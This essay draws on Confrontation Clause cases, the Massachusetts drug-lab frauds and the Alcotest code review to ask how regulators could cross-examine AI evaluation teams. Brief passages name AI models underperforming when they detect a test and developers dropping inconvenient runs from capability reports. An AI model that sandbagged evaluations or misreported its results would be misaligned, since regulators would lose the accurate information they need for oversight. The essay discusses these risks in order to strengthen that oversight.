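Ginsburg accepted that Caylor would probably not have remembered this test, but she thought Bullcoming's lawyer could still have questioned him about his skill, care and honesty. She also cited a Colorado laboratory that produced at least 206 flawed blood-alcohol readings in three years. An analyst there had added the wrong amount of a reference chemical to the samples, which made the machine read too high. A surrogate could have described how that machine worked without knowing about the analyst's mistake.

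Justice Kennedy, again dissenting for four, called the demand for Caylor "a hollow formality". Razatos helped oversee the state's testing programmes and could explain every step. The laboratory tested samples in batches of 40 to 60 and labelled them with numbers that nobody matched to names until the testing was over, so an analyst had little chance to slant a result against a particular driver. Kennedy was right that blind testing protects against bias, and it may well protect better than questioning. But people who evaluate an AI model for its developer normally know whose model it is and what result the developer would welcome.

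He also reported that subpoenas to New Mexico's analysts in impaired-driving cases had risen 71% in two years, to 1,600, for a staff of ten. Ginsburg replied that he had not said how often those analysts testified. Virginia's experience suggests her objection was fair.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, whose vote the majority needed, listed what the case did not decide. It might have come out differently if the witness had been a supervisor who watched the test or a reviewer with some personal connection to it, or if an expert had given an independent opinion about a report that the prosecution never put in evidence. Ginsburg suggested that the prosecution could also have avoided the problem by having Razatos retest the stored blood and testify to his own result, but only Justice Scalia joined that part of her opinion.

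### Williams: a majority for the argument, and a conviction upheld

The Court considered an expert's independent opinion a year later, in *Williams v. Illinois* (2012). Police had sent swabs from a rape victim to a private laboratory, which returned a DNA profile. Sandra Lambatos, a state analyst, found that the profile matched Sandy Williams, who was already in the police database. She testified about the match, but nobody from the private laboratory testified. Justice Elena Kagan recounted in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) that Lambatos did not know how the laboratory had produced the profile, or even whether it came from the victim's swabs.

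Four justices reasoned that Lambatos had repeated the laboratory's finding only to explain her own opinion, so the prosecution had not offered it as true and the Confrontation Clause did not apply. The other five rejected this theory, because a match with Williams was evidence against him only if the profile really was the attacker's. But Justice Thomas, one of the five, voted to uphold the conviction because he considered the laboratory's report too informal to be testimonial. Williams lost even though a majority had accepted his main argument, and for the next 12 years lower courts disagreed about which theory to follow.

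Kagan, who dissented, thought Lambatos could have testified properly with a small change. *Sixth Amendment — Confrontation Clause — Smith v. Arizona*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, explains that Lambatos could have said that *if* the laboratory had obtained the profile soundly from the victim's swabs, then the profile matched Williams. The prosecution would have had to prove that condition with another witness.

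### Smith: an "independent opinion" from another analyst's notes

In December 2019 police in Yuma County, Arizona, found Jason Smith in a shed with what looked like a large quantity of drugs. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at the state crime laboratory, tested eight items, typed notes on her work and signed a two-page report. She then left the laboratory for unexplained reasons. Three weeks before the trial the prosecutors replaced her with Greggory Longoni, who had not worked on the case. They said in a filing that he would provide "an independent opinion" and that he "is expected to have the same conclusion".

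Longoni told the jury which tests Rast had run and that she had followed the laboratory's procedures. Asked whether she had run a blank sample to check for contamination, he answered, "According to the notes, yes." He then gave his opinion that one item was marijuana, and also gave opinions on three others. Arizona's appeals court approved this testimony, using the theory that four justices had accepted in *Williams*.

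The Supreme Court rejected that theory and vacated the judgment. Kagan's reasoning for the majority in *Smith* can be set out in five steps:

1. Longoni's opinion was that the item was marijuana, but he had never tested it.
2. He based the opinion on Rast's written statements that she had run certain tests in a certain way and got certain results.
3. Those statements support the opinion only if they are true. If Rast had invented her results, the opinion would be worthless.
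4. By having Longoni repeat the statements in support of his opinion, the prosecution was therefore asking the jury to believe them.
5. An out-of-court statement used to prove what it asserts is hearsay. If the statement is also testimonial, the defendant has a right to question the person who made it, and that person was Rast.

Calling the statements the "basis" of an opinion changes none of these steps. If it did, Kagan wrote, any trained surrogate, "however remote from the case", could bring any laboratory report into court.

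Some uses of a statement don't depend on its truth. Kagan's example was *Tennessee v. Street* (1985), in which a murder defendant claimed that the sheriff had read him an accomplice's confession and forced him to repeat it. Prosecutors introduced the accomplice's confession to show how much the two confessions differed, which did not depend on whether the accomplice had told the truth. Similarly, an examiner who produced an early draft of an AI evaluation report to show that someone had later changed the conclusion would not be relying on the draft being true.

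Longoni could still have described from his own knowledge how the laboratory normally worked, or answered hypothetical questions, as long as the prosecution separately proved the assumptions behind them.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that the judgment could not stand but called the majority's reasoning a "crippling wound on modern evidence law". Courts once made experts answer hypothetical questions, one of which ran to 83 typed pages, but abandoned the practice as a failure. Alito would have let Longoni give an opinion based on the notes and disclose their contents where that helped the jury, with an instruction that jurors use them only to judge the opinion. It is hard to see how jurors could follow that instruction, because judging the opinion means deciding whether the notes are true.

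Alito's better argument is that all experts rely on what other people have told them. Sharp (2026), in *Smith v. Arizona and the Problem of Teams*, considers it strong and largely unanswered. Kagan answered it briefly in a footnote, saying that people generally don't write books, journals and scientific studies to serve as evidence in a prosecution, so relying on them raises no serious confrontation problem.

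Even Alito thought that Longoni had gone too far. Longoni did not know whether Rast had performed the tests she recorded, or had performed them correctly, so he could not testify that she had. All nine justices therefore agreed that a witness cannot vouch for a colleague's work just because he has read the colleague's notes.

### When are notes testimonial?

The Court left Arizona's courts to decide whether Rast's notes were testimonial. Kagan suggested asking why an analyst made each record. Records that analysts keep to satisfy an accrediting body, for internal quality control or as reminders to themselves would not be testimonial. A testimonial record must have "a focus on court". Rast's notes might well have had that focus, since the police request that prompted her tests named Smith, listed the charges and mentioned that a trial date had been set.

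Two justices in the majority declined to join this guidance. Thomas kept to his formality test. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that a statement's purpose should matter at all, and asked whose purpose a judge should consider when the analyst and the police had different ones.

Gorsuch returned to the subject in March 2025, when the Court declined to hear *Franklin v. New York*. An agency that advises judges on bail had interviewed Cid Franklin after his arrest. Prosecutors later used its report as evidence of his guilt, and Franklin never got to question the author. New York's highest court allowed this because the agency had written the report for administrative purposes. Gorsuch listed four different versions of the purpose test in the Supreme Court's own decisions and suggested that courts simply ask whether the government is using a witness's statement in place of live testimony. His approach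 would probably widen the right to confront witnesses. Alito (2025) also thought the law unstable but went further, calling for the Court to reconsider *Crawford* itself without committing to a replacement.

An AI regulator could ask Gorsuch's question and ignore the rest of the argument. A developer's raw logs, like other business records, would probably not be testimonial. But once the developer relies on a log entry to persuade the regulator that a run crashed, the regulator has a reason to question whoever wrote the entry, regardless of why they wrote it.

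### Supervisors, reviewers and retests since 2024

Sharp considers retesting the practice most likely to survive a challenge, and reports that a federal court in Ohio accepted a retesting witness within two weeks of *Smith*. The witness had tested the same sample herself and was describing her own work.

Courts have been less willing to accept testimony from supervisors. Kimberly Dunlap, an analyst in Massachusetts, found an opioid medication in orange strips that a lawyer had allegedly passed to a prisoner. She had left the laboratory by the trial three years later, and a supervisor testified in her place after reviewing her work, a review that Law360's *Prosecutors, Defense Face Confrontation Crisis After Smith* (2025) describes as thorough. In September 2025 the state's highest court held that this violated the Confrontation Clause. Olson's *SJC curtails substitution of forensic expert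 witnesses* (2025) explains that the supervisor's opinion had relied on Dunlap's notes and data, and that the court overturned a rule of evidence that had allowed such testimony. Ankney's *Maine Supreme Judicial Court Vacates Conviction Based on Confrontation Clause* (2025) reports that Maine's highest court had already thrown out a conviction for a fatal drug sale because a toxicologist had testified about tests that other people performed.

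Technical reviewers check an analyst's data and conclusions before the laboratory issues a report, so they have at least seen the case before trial. Mississippi has long let them testify if they have "intimate knowledge" of the work, and Casemine's commentary *Reaffirming the "Intimate Knowledge" Standard* reports that the state's supreme court kept this rule in November 2025. A Minnesota court allowed a reviewer to testify in 2024 because she had independently examined the DNA profiles. Sharp is sceptical of that ruling because the reviewer would still have had to trust that the analyst followed the laboratory's procedures.

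North Carolina's appeals court has reached different results in two cases about reviewers who testified on laboratory tests. NC Criminal Law's *Considering Recent Confrontation Clause Cases from the Court of Appeals* (2026), a post on a University of North Carolina blog, compares the rulings. In *State v. Holt*, the reviewer had done his own calculations from the blood test data and reached the same figure as the analyst. The court still found an error. The reviewer admitted that clots, fermentation, leaks or air bubbles could have spoiled the test and that he had been unable to check for them. Two weeks later, in *State v. Wise*, the court let a supervisor testify about toxicology results that she had reviewed and certified, because the figures came from the laboratory's instruments. The state's supreme court stayed *Holt* in June 2026.

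In a third case, *State v. Phillips*, the same court let a nurse conclude from a colleague's photographs that a victim had been strangled. The court reasoned that she could examine the photographs herself, whereas the accuracy of a drug or DNA test depends on whether an absent analyst did it properly.

Deciding who must testify is harder when a team did the testing. Sharp cites prosecutors' estimate that 14 to 30 people may contribute to the forensic work on one case. In an Ohio case, the two analysts who drew the final conclusions about DNA evidence had not been in the laboratory where others tested it. The appeals court held that the defendant was entitled to question the people who had handled the samples. In a Texas case, the laboratory had more than 200 scientists, each doing one part of the work, and the court accepted a witness who had drawn his own conclusions from the data. A Michigan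 court could not determine what the lawyers meant by "raw data" and sent the question back to the trial judge. A laboratory could avoid the problem by giving each case to a single analyst, but Sharp points out that it might then lose the checks that teamwork provides.

These decisions are less contradictory if one considers which kind of mistake worried each court. A reviewer who recalculates a result may well catch an analyst's mistake in interpreting the data, but can't catch one made before there were any data unless it left a trace.

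### Who knows what in an AI evaluation

The earlier invented report described 300 failed attacks on a simulated industrial control network, with 20 more runs discarded as crashes. Suppose a contractor wrote the task and ran the attempts, an engineer who has since left the developer decided which runs to discard, and the developer's policy lead signed the report. The regulator calls the policy lead as a witness, who says, "I have reviewed the records, and in my opinion the model cannot do this."

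Kagan's steps apply with little change. The opinion is sound only if the 20 discarded runs were crashes, and the policy lead's only evidence for that is a spreadsheet the engineer left behind. In the invented case, two of the 20 were successes, so the policy lead would repeat a false statement in good faith. No rule stops a regulator from hearing this testimony, but the policy lead's confidence should not make the regulator trust the spreadsheet more.

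The table divides the knowledge behind such a report among five hypothetical people. In a small team, one person may do several of these jobs.

| Person | Knows first-hand | Must take from others |
|---|---|---|
| Task author | What the task was meant to measure, and which parts of a real attack it leaves out | How hard the team tried to get the model to succeed |
| Test operator | Which prompts and tools the team tried or gave up on, and what happened when a run stopped | Whether the task resembles a real attack |
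| Grader's owner (whoever built or checked the grader) | What counted as a success, and how often the grader disagreed with human checks | Which runs never reached the grader |
| Analyst | Which runs went into the count, and what other ways of counting would have shown | Why a run stopped |
| Signatory | Who chose the final wording, and who objected to it | Almost everything about the tests themselves |

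The discarded runs show why one witness may not be enough. The operator might truthfully say, "I marked those runs as unclear," and the analyst might truthfully say, "I treated unclear runs as crashes." Each might have assumed that the other had read the transcripts, so someone who questioned only one of them would probably miss the mistake.

The signatory matters too, because if someone softened the conclusion between the draft and the final version, the operator may not know who did it. But a regulator that questions only the signatory will learn about the wording and little about the tests.

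### Is a well-prepared substitute better?

A developer could reasonably reply that the operator is often the wrong person to ask. Someone who launched 320 runs may not understand the statistics, or may have seen only part of the project. A senior scientist who has spent two weeks studying the raw record could answer questions about all five jobs. Kennedy made this argument for Razatos, and it is stronger for AI tests than for blood tests. Nobody can check afterwards whether Caylor's sample had a bubble in it, but a full transcript of an AI test records what the model did at each step. A substitute who reads the transcripts of the 20 discarded runs is much like the nurse with the photographs, and may find the two successes that the engineer missed.

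The substitute is therefore the better witness on some questions, such as whether finding no failures in 300 attempts supports the report's claim, or whether a different scoring rule would have changed the result. Answering these takes expertise and a complete record, and the operator's memory adds little.

The substitute is much weaker on anything the team did not write down. A transcript doesn't show which prompts the operator thought of but never tried, whether a manager asked for a second look at the failures but not at the successes, or any runs that nobody logged. On these matters the substitute can only report what colleagues have said, probably after the developer's lawyers have spoken to them as well. If the regulator already has the raw record, the substitute may offer little more than an explanation of it.

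It also matters who picks the substitute. In the New Mexico Court of Appeals' *State v. Gabaldon* (2026), prosecutors had cut their list of witnesses from a private DNA laboratory to four analysts or reviewers, dropping every technician. They may have had good practical reasons. A developer would also be tempted to send its most fluent speaker, who may be the person with the least to reveal. The case for letting the examiner choose the witness is therefore strongest for questions about what happened during the tests. A regulator could accept the developer's substitute for questions about method.

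Departed staff are harder to question, because a regulator may have no power to summon them. *Crawford* makes an exception for unavailable witnesses who have already faced cross-examination. A regulator could adopt a similar rule and question the operator on the record soon after testing ends, while the operator still works there and remembers the runs. Smith's trial took place about 21 months after his arrest, and Dunlap's evidence came up three years after her test, but an AI regulator could act within weeks. If the operator has already left and nobody else saw the work, the regulator should treat the unrecorded steps as unverified, however well the substitute has prepared, and consider asking for a new test.

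## The Massachusetts drug laboratories: fraud that cross-examination missed

Annie Dookhan was the kind of witness that *Smith v. Arizona* would later require. She signed her own drug certificates, still worked at the laboratory, and went to court when prosecutors called her. According to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory* (2014), she testified 32 times between 22 June 2011 and 9 February 2012. By then she had spent at least two years reporting tests she had not done, and her supervisors had concluded that she had forged a colleague's initials, but cross-examination did not expose her.

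### How Dookhan produced her results

Dookhan joined the Hinton drug laboratory in Boston in November 2003. Two chemists normally handled each sample. The primary chemist ran quick bench tests, such as looking for crystals under a microscope, wrote down a likely identification, and put a little of the sample in a vial. A second chemist then used a machine to compare the chemical make-up of the vial's contents with that of a known drug. If the result didn't match the primary chemist's identification, the vial usually went back to that chemist.

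According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's opinion in *Commonwealth v. Scott* (2014), Dookhan admitted to the police that for two to three years she had grouped together samples from different cases that looked alike, tested a few, and reported results for all of them. She also admitted that on at least a few occasions she had turned a negative sample into a positive one. The Inspector General found that she had tampered with vials that were returned to her, then resubmitted them. The second chemist was a weak check on the first because the first chemist prepared the material that the second one tested.

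She also faked evidence that the machine worked. On four days in May 2011 it failed to detect cocaine and codeine in a test mixture that contained both, and Dookhan recorded that it had detected them. She then signed the form a second time, as its reviewer.

Her output was extraordinary from the start. These are the Inspector General's counts of samples for which each person was the primary chemist:

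| Period | Dookhan | Next most productive chemist |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 8,391 | 3,640 (yearly average, 2004–05) |
| 2005 | 8,777 | 3,640 (yearly average, 2004–05) |
| January–June 2009 | 2,586 | 1,584 |
| 2010 | 6,466 | 3,329 |

In 2010 she also spent 201.5 documented hours on court appearances. If she worked 250 days of seven and a half hours, she reported about 29 samples for each remaining day in the laboratory. Her supervisors attributed this to efficiency and unpaid overtime. The table also suggests that her confession may have been incomplete, since she reported more samples in 2004 and 2005, years before the period she admitted to, than in 2010.

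Another obvious check, the share of negative results, would not have exposed the fraud. Dookhan reported 3.8% of her samples as negative, within the range of 2.2% to 8.5% among the laboratory's chemists.

### What exposed her

Some of Dookhan's colleagues had suspected her. Michael Lawler secretly checked how much of her testing chemicals she was using and how many microscope slides she threw away. When he took his suspicions to the chemists' union, an official warned him against defaming a colleague. Another chemist saw that the machine results disagreed with Dookhan's bench tests unusually often. In January 2010 two supervisors audited a month of her paperwork and found only some missing entries. They did not look at the machine data, which for one sample in the audit showed no cocaine in the first two runs and a very strong cocaine signal in the third.

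Dookhan was finally exposed by a missing database entry. On 16 June 2011 an evidence officer was typing in results when the software did not fill in the chemist's name, which it normally did for samples that had been signed out. Dookhan had taken 90 samples without authorization. Her supervisors found blank lines in the logbook where the sign-out should have been. By the next day someone had filled them in with the initials of an officer who had not been at work. When shown the logbook, Dookhan neither admitted nor denied it, and said, "I can see why you would think that."

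Her managers moved her to a desk job writing the laboratory's procedures, let her go on testing for a while, and told nobody outside the building for more than five months. A health department lawyer then investigated and asked some good questions, but three supervisors who knew of other forgeries or suspicions told him that the integrity of her work was not in doubt. He did not interview the chemists who had complained about her. His superiors had asked him only to confirm what had happened to the 90 samples.

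The State Police took over the laboratory in July 2012, and within days two employees told them about Dookhan. Officers questioned her on 28 August and she confessed. A skilled questioner with information from her colleagues could evidently get her to tell the truth, at least once the investigation was criminal.

### Farak and the withheld worksheets

Sonja Farak, a chemist at the state's laboratory in Amherst, was using the laboratory's drugs. According to a summary of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Committee for Public Counsel Services v. Attorney General*, she stole from samples that police had submitted and consumed the laboratory's "standards", the known drugs that chemists compare samples with. In January 2013 a colleague who was matching samples to certificates could not find the drugs from two cases, and a search found them in Farak's workspace. She pleaded guilty a year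 later.

Defendants needed to know how long Farak's misconduct had been going on. A judge heard live testimony on the question in 2013 and concluded that it had started only about six months before her arrest. But the Attorney General's office had not handed over worksheets from her drug treatment, which pointed to drug use in 2011. According to a timeline in *Farak documents*, the defence lawyer Luke Ryan discovered the withheld evidence in November 2014.

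The *Caldwell Report* (2016), the Attorney General's own investigation, drew on two later grand juries that heard from Farak and other state chemists. Farak testified under a grant of immunity, which removed her main reason for keeping quiet. The ACLU of Massachusetts (2017) recorded in a petition that the state had by then admitted to nearly a decade of misconduct by Farak. Another judge held a six-day hearing on the missing documents and found in 2017 that state lawyers had committed a fraud on the court. The first hearing had reached the wrong answer largely because it lacked those documents.

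### How many convictions fell

Dookhan may have been involved in testing samples in more than 40,000 cases. In *Scott* the judges ruled that a defendant whose certificate she had signed as a testing chemist did not have to prove that she had cheated in that case. In *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017) they counted more than 20,000 defendants who had yet to seek relief, and ordered prosecutors to drop every case they would not or could not retry. According to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General, courts dismissed over 21,000 convictions as a result, and a further 16,000 after the Farak ruling in 2018.

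The Farak dismissals went beyond the certificates she had signed. Criminal Legal News' *Massachusetts Supreme Court Tosses Thousands of Drug Cases After Lab Tech Scandal* reports that they also included every methamphetamine case tested at Amherst while she worked there, and every case tested there from January 2009 until her arrest, regardless of who signed the certificate. A colleague who compared a sample with a standard that Farak had tampered with could have testified honestly and carefully and still been wrong. AI evaluators who all rely on one faulty grader could be wrong in the same way.

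### What a defence lawyer could have asked

Most defendants never had a chance to question Dookhan because they pleaded guilty, often after seeing a certificate she had signed. But when she did testify, some of her lies were easy to check. She swore that she had a master's degree in chemistry, but a call to the university would have shown that she had never enrolled in the programme. She was also sending out two versions of her CV, one with the degree finished and the other with it in progress, so a lawyer who received only one had nothing to compare it with.

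Her output posed a similar problem. If a lawyer had asked in January 2010 how many samples she had analysed the previous month, the true answer, 617, would have meant little to anyone who didn't know that her supervisor considered 150 to 350 acceptable. Individual defendants didn't have the laboratory's figures for every chemist.

The most useful question would probably have been whether the machine had ever produced a different result for the sample. The Inspector General found that the laboratory usually gave prosecutors a packet containing only the machine run that confirmed the final result. His office had to reconstruct the other runs from raw data on the instruments. Of 112,609 samples run between 2002 and 2012, chemists had run 9,483 more than once. In 3,250 of those, the machine results conflicted with the bench tests, differed between runs, or showed nothing the first time. All the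 laboratory's chemists had such samples, and many of the repeat runs had innocent explanations. An honest chemist would presumably have disclosed the extra runs if asked, but the lawyer had no particular reason to ask.

Dookhan would have lied about whether she had done the bench tests. Lawler's secret checks might have contradicted her, but no defence lawyer knew about them.

An expert could have helped, and the laboratory sometimes let defence chemists retest or reweigh samples, but a retest in a single case was a poor way to discover the fraud. Even dry-labbed results were often right, because most powders that police seize as cocaine are cocaine. When the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General later reviewed more than 15,000 samples, retesting confirmed the laboratory's findings in the vast majority of cases, even though many of the retested samples had conflicting original results.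 A defendant who paid for an expert would probably have learned that the certificate was correct and dropped the matter.

### Research on cross-examination and bad science

Studies of other trials suggest that the problem extends beyond Massachusetts and its lawyers. In *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, Brandon Garrett and Peter Neufeld (2009) looked for the trial transcripts of 156 people who were convicted after a forensic analyst testified and later cleared by DNA tests, and found 137. In 82 of those trials, or 60%, an analyst for the prosecution had misstated the data or drawn conclusions that no data supported. These 72 analysts came from 52 laboratories, practices or hospitals.

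This study is the source of the 60% figure that Justice Scalia cited in *Melendez-Diaz*, but its findings on cross-examination give his argument little support. Defence lawyers rarely cross-examined the analysts about the invalid parts of their testimony or had experts of their own, and judges seldom acted when lawyers objected.

The study doesn't measure how often cross-examination fails, because it included only innocent people who were convicted and so excluded any trial in which good questions led to an acquittal. Most of the testimony concerned blood typing and hair comparison, where the common fault was exaggeration. A lawyer with some training in statistics could have spotted many of those exaggerations from the testimony alone, but could not have spotted Dookhan's faked tests that way.

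Experiments with mock jurors avoid the selection problem, because the researchers decide which evidence is flawed. In *Reasoning About Scientific Evidence* (1999), Margaret Bull Kovera, Bradley McAuliff and Kellye Hebert varied the quality of an expert's research in a simulated hostile-workplace trial. Cross-examination did not help the jurors make better use of the evidence. In *Cross-Examination Educates Jurors About Missing Control Groups in Scientific Evidence* (2015), Jacqueline Austin and Kovera found that a scientifically informed cross-examination did help jurors recognise a study that lacked a control group, but a lawyer can explain that flaw in a minute.

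More criticism does not necessarily produce better judgement. In *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors About Unreliable Expert Evidence*, Levett and Kovera (2008) had mock jurors read a trial in which a second expert sometimes criticised the first. The criticism made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, whether the first expert's research was good or bad. In *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence*, Thompson and Scurich (2019) found that jurors at a county courthouse trusted a bite-mark expert less, and were less likely to convict, when he admitted under questioning that his method was subjective or that he had seen irrelevant information about the case.

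These experiments measure whether an audience understands a flaw once a lawyer has pointed it out. The researchers planted the flaw and wrote the questions, so the experiments provide almost no evidence on whether a lawyer would have found it. An AI regulator is more likely to have trouble finding a flaw than understanding it. Its staff should follow an argument about control groups better than a jury would, but someone still has to discover that 20 runs are missing.

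### Does the prospect of questioning deter carelessness?

Even if questioning rarely catches anyone, it might make people more careful beforehand. Scalia relied partly on this reasonable argument. An evaluator who expects to explain every excluded run may keep better notes, or may read the transcript before calling a run a crash. If deterrence works, few errors will come up in hearings, so counting only those errors will underestimate the value of the hearings.

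Direct evidence of deterrence is scarce, partly because nobody can count the shortcuts that people decide against. The Hinton laboratory allows a rough comparison, because its chemists rarely testified until the *Melendez-Diaz* ruling and often did afterwards. Dookhan's output fell for a few months after the ruling, as everyone's did, then climbed back to nearly twice that of the next chemist, and she kept dry-labbing until 2011. The Inspector General found no evidence that any other chemist faked tests between 2002 and 2012, before or after the ruling. The prospect of testifying therefore did not deter Dookhan, and the other chemists were apparently not committing fraud that it could have deterred. Carelessness might still have declined, but nobody seems to have measured it.

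The ruling may even have made Dookhan more valuable to her managers. Court appearances took chemists away from their benches while samples piled up, and she was the only chemist whose testing output recovered. AI evaluators who must prepare for a hearing as a release date approaches could face similar pressure to cut corners in their other work.

Psychology offers some indirect support for deterrence, with conditions. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on people who knew they would have to justify their decisions. They thought more carefully and self-critically mainly when they knew about this requirement before forming an opinion, and when the audience was well informed, had unknown views, and cared about accuracy and how people reached their decisions. People who had already committed themselves tended to defend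 what they had done.

Dookhan faced few questioners of that kind. The defence lawyer's preferred answer was obvious, and the lawyer usually knew less chemistry than she did. A regulator could do better on both points. It would have to announce before testing starts that it may question the team, because evaluators who learn of the hearing only after finishing their report will probably prepare to defend it.

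### Checks that look across many cases

Three other checks could have found Dookhan without anyone asking her a question. The laboratory already had weak versions of two of them.

The laboratory's supervisor carried out monthly audits, which covered 61 of the 23,322 samples analysed in 2009, or about one in 380. He told chemists which samples he had chosen and watched them repeat the bench tests. A chemist who had skipped a test would do it properly in front of him, and the audit would show nothing wrong unless the original guess had been mistaken. He did not routinely look at the machine's data. In the summer of 2011, Dookhan signed off on audits that included her own samples.

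A better audit would have started with a spreadsheet of the monthly totals, which were enough to single her out in her first full year. The rate at which her vials came back from the machine would have strengthened the suspicion. Neither figure proves fraud, since some people are fast and some samples are easy, but an investigator could use the two together to decide whom to question and which samples to pull.

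**Retesting** checks a result more directly, if the material survives. The State Police retested some samples that Dookhan had called positive and found them negative, which supported her confession. Police departments had already routinely destroyed about 650 of the 2,987 samples on the Inspector General's retest list. Initial tests of 1,203 of the rest with a handheld scanner agreed with the laboratory on 739 and were inconclusive or inconsistent on 464, which then had to go to an outside laboratory.

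The Hinton laboratory had no equivalent of **blind proficiency testing**, in which someone disguises a sample with a known answer as ordinary work. This tests the whole process, including how people behave when they think nobody is checking. If someone had placed a harmless white powder among Dookhan's similar-looking samples, she might well have reported it as cocaine. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (2020), by Callan Hundt and colleagues, reports that Houston's forensic laboratory submitted 973 such samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts had completed 901 of them and recognised only 51 as tests. The practice is still unusual. In a US Justice Department survey covering 2014, only about one in ten public crime laboratories used it.

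A regulator could try something similar with AI evaluators by giving a team a model secretly trained to have a dangerous ability and seeing whether the team finds the ability. Disguising the test would be harder than with a drug sample, because evaluators usually know which model they are testing and may work with its developer for weeks. Still, if a team missed the planted ability, the regulator would learn more about how well the team draws out a model's abilities than it could from an hour of the team's testimony.

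Blind tests have limits too. They show how often a laboratory gets the answer wrong, but may not show why. They also can't reveal who changed the wording of a conclusion or why a team abandoned a promising line of attack, so someone has to ask the people involved.

### What the examiner needs beforehand

An examiner of AI evaluators should get the raw record well before the hearing, directly from the system that ran the tests, because the evaluators might select what to hand over. The Hinton discovery packets looked complete but left out the conflicting runs. In the invented case of 300 failed attacks, a full list of runs would have 320 entries, and the examiner would first ask about the other 20.

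The examiner also needs something to compare the record with. One team's exclusion rate of 6% is hard to interpret alone, but it would stand out if other teams running the same software excluded 1%. Individual developers may not have such figures, but a regulator that receives reports from every developer could collect them, much as a statewide defence office could have compared Dookhan's two CVs.

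An expert should read the record first and help write the questions. The examiner should also be able to speak privately to people who didn't sign the report. Dookhan's fellow chemists knew far more than her managers admitted, and the one who went to his union came away too frightened to speak up. A junior engineer at an AI developer would have similar reasons to stay silent in front of a superior.

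Finally, the examiner needs the power to order a new test, because a truthful witness may not know the answer. Dookhan told investigators that she might be unable to say which samples she had tested properly, and the judges in *Scott* doubted that her testimony, "even if truthful", could settle any particular case. An engineer who deleted the transcripts of 20 discarded runs may also answer honestly without being able to help the examiner.

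## Breath-test machines and DNA software: questioning an automated pipeline

Prosecutors could put Annie Dookhan on a witness stand, but much of the evidence that courts now hear comes from machines, which can't be questioned under oath. An AI evaluation is more like that evidence than like Dookhan's bench tests. Software runs the tasks and another AI model often grades the attempts, so anyone who wants to examine the result live must first decide whom to question.

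### Why a machine makes an awkward witness

Courts distrust second-hand statements because the original speaker may have lied, spoken ambiguously, forgotten or misperceived what happened. They rely on the oath and cross-examination to expose these faults. Many judges assume machines don't have these faults and treat a machine's output as a physical object, like a knife. Andrea Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017) describes a federal appeals court that admitted a Google Earth map to show which side of the Mexican border an arrest happened on. The judges agreed that the map's marker would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it by hand.

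Roth argues that machines have faults of their own, which she calls "black box dangers". She groups them by how they mislead:

- **Falsehood by design.** Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions during pollution tests. A system that learns can also arrive at deception without anyone programming it. In one experiment, robots competing for food learned to suppress signals that gave away its location.
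- **Inarticulateness.** A thermometer in front of an air-conditioning duct may be accurate about the air that reaches it and misleading about the room. A program that calls a cause of death "most likely" leaves the reader to guess how likely.
- **Analytical error.** The code may contain a mistake, the programmer may have made a poor assumption, or the system may have learned from examples unlike the case at hand.

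All of these have counterparts in AI evaluation. Researchers fear that a model could underperform when it detects a test, which is close to what the Volkswagen software did.

Roth thinks courts may sometimes need to question the programmer, but she denies that the programmer is the real witness. Someone who writes software for a breath-test machine has not measured anybody's breath, and programmers often can't predict what a complex program will do, especially one that learns. She compares the programmer to an expert witness's doctoral supervisor, who shaped the expert's opinions but does not have to testify about them. She is also skeptical of experts who read out a machine's result, much as the substitute analysts in *Bullcoming* and *Smith* relied on a colleague's notes. Such testimony can create "a veneer of scrutiny" while nobody examines the machine.

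Roth would let the opposing side use the machine before trial and change its inputs, which is the nearest equivalent to asking an expert a hypothetical question. She would also require disclosure of the machine's earlier outputs and, where necessary, its source code. She does not think validation studies are enough, because researchers often run them under ideal conditions, while investigators use the software on messy samples that people find hard to interpret.

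Some judges have called confronting a machine impossible or impractical. Welton (2024) replies that which rights are useful depends on the type of machine, and tries to match each type with the rights that suit it. This seems right, because a lawyer can learn a good deal about a thermometer by checking where it stood, but very little about a DNA program that way.

### The Alcotest's source code

In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Chun* (2008), 20 people charged with drunk driving challenged Draeger's Alcotest 7110, a breath-test machine. The court appointed a retired judge, who heard 13 witnesses over four months. Draeger refused to hand over its source code, so the evidence on accuracy came from testing the machine on samples of known alcohol content. The court saw some logic in this, since a machine that repeatedly measures known samples correctly may not need explaining. But an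 Alcotest printout was enough to convict a driver, and once Draeger had joined the case, the court sent it back for a review of the code and let the defendants propose an independent software house to do it.

These proceedings revealed a fault that four months of testimony had not. The Alcotest measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell, so two breaths give four readings. If the readings differ too much, the driver blows a third time, which makes six readings. The programmer had reserved space for only four, so the program altered the second breath's fuel-cell reading. If that reading had been the lowest of the six, the machine reported the next lowest instead.

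To see the effect, take some invented readings, with infrared first:

| | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| First breath | 0.110 | 0.111 |
| Second breath | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| Third breath | 0.082 | 0.083 |

The second and third breaths agree closely enough to count. Their lowest reading is 0.079, which the machine should truncate to 0.07. With the fault, it would report 0.08, the level at which New Jersey treats a driver as drunk.

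Draeger's own expert identified the error. The programmer, Shaffer, then testified that he was responsible for it, explained how it worked, and supplied a formula for correcting past results, which was possible because the printouts still showed all six readings correctly. The retired judge found his testimony "completely reliable". In *Chun*, live questioning was most useful after someone had read the code. Before then, a lawyer would have had no reason to ask Shaffer how many readings the program could hold.

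The state had made the error harder to notice by doubling the permitted difference between breaths, so fewer drivers had to give a third sample. The court estimated that as many as 5% of tests would ordinarily need one.

The review also showed that someone had disabled a feature that shuts the machine down after a catastrophic error. Most of the experts thought the machine would just freeze without it, and the court found no credible evidence of wrong results. A defence expert claimed to have found thousands of other programming errors, which the court dismissed as matters of style or theory. Code reviews produce many such complaints, and a regulator would need staff who can tell which of the alleged errors could change a result.

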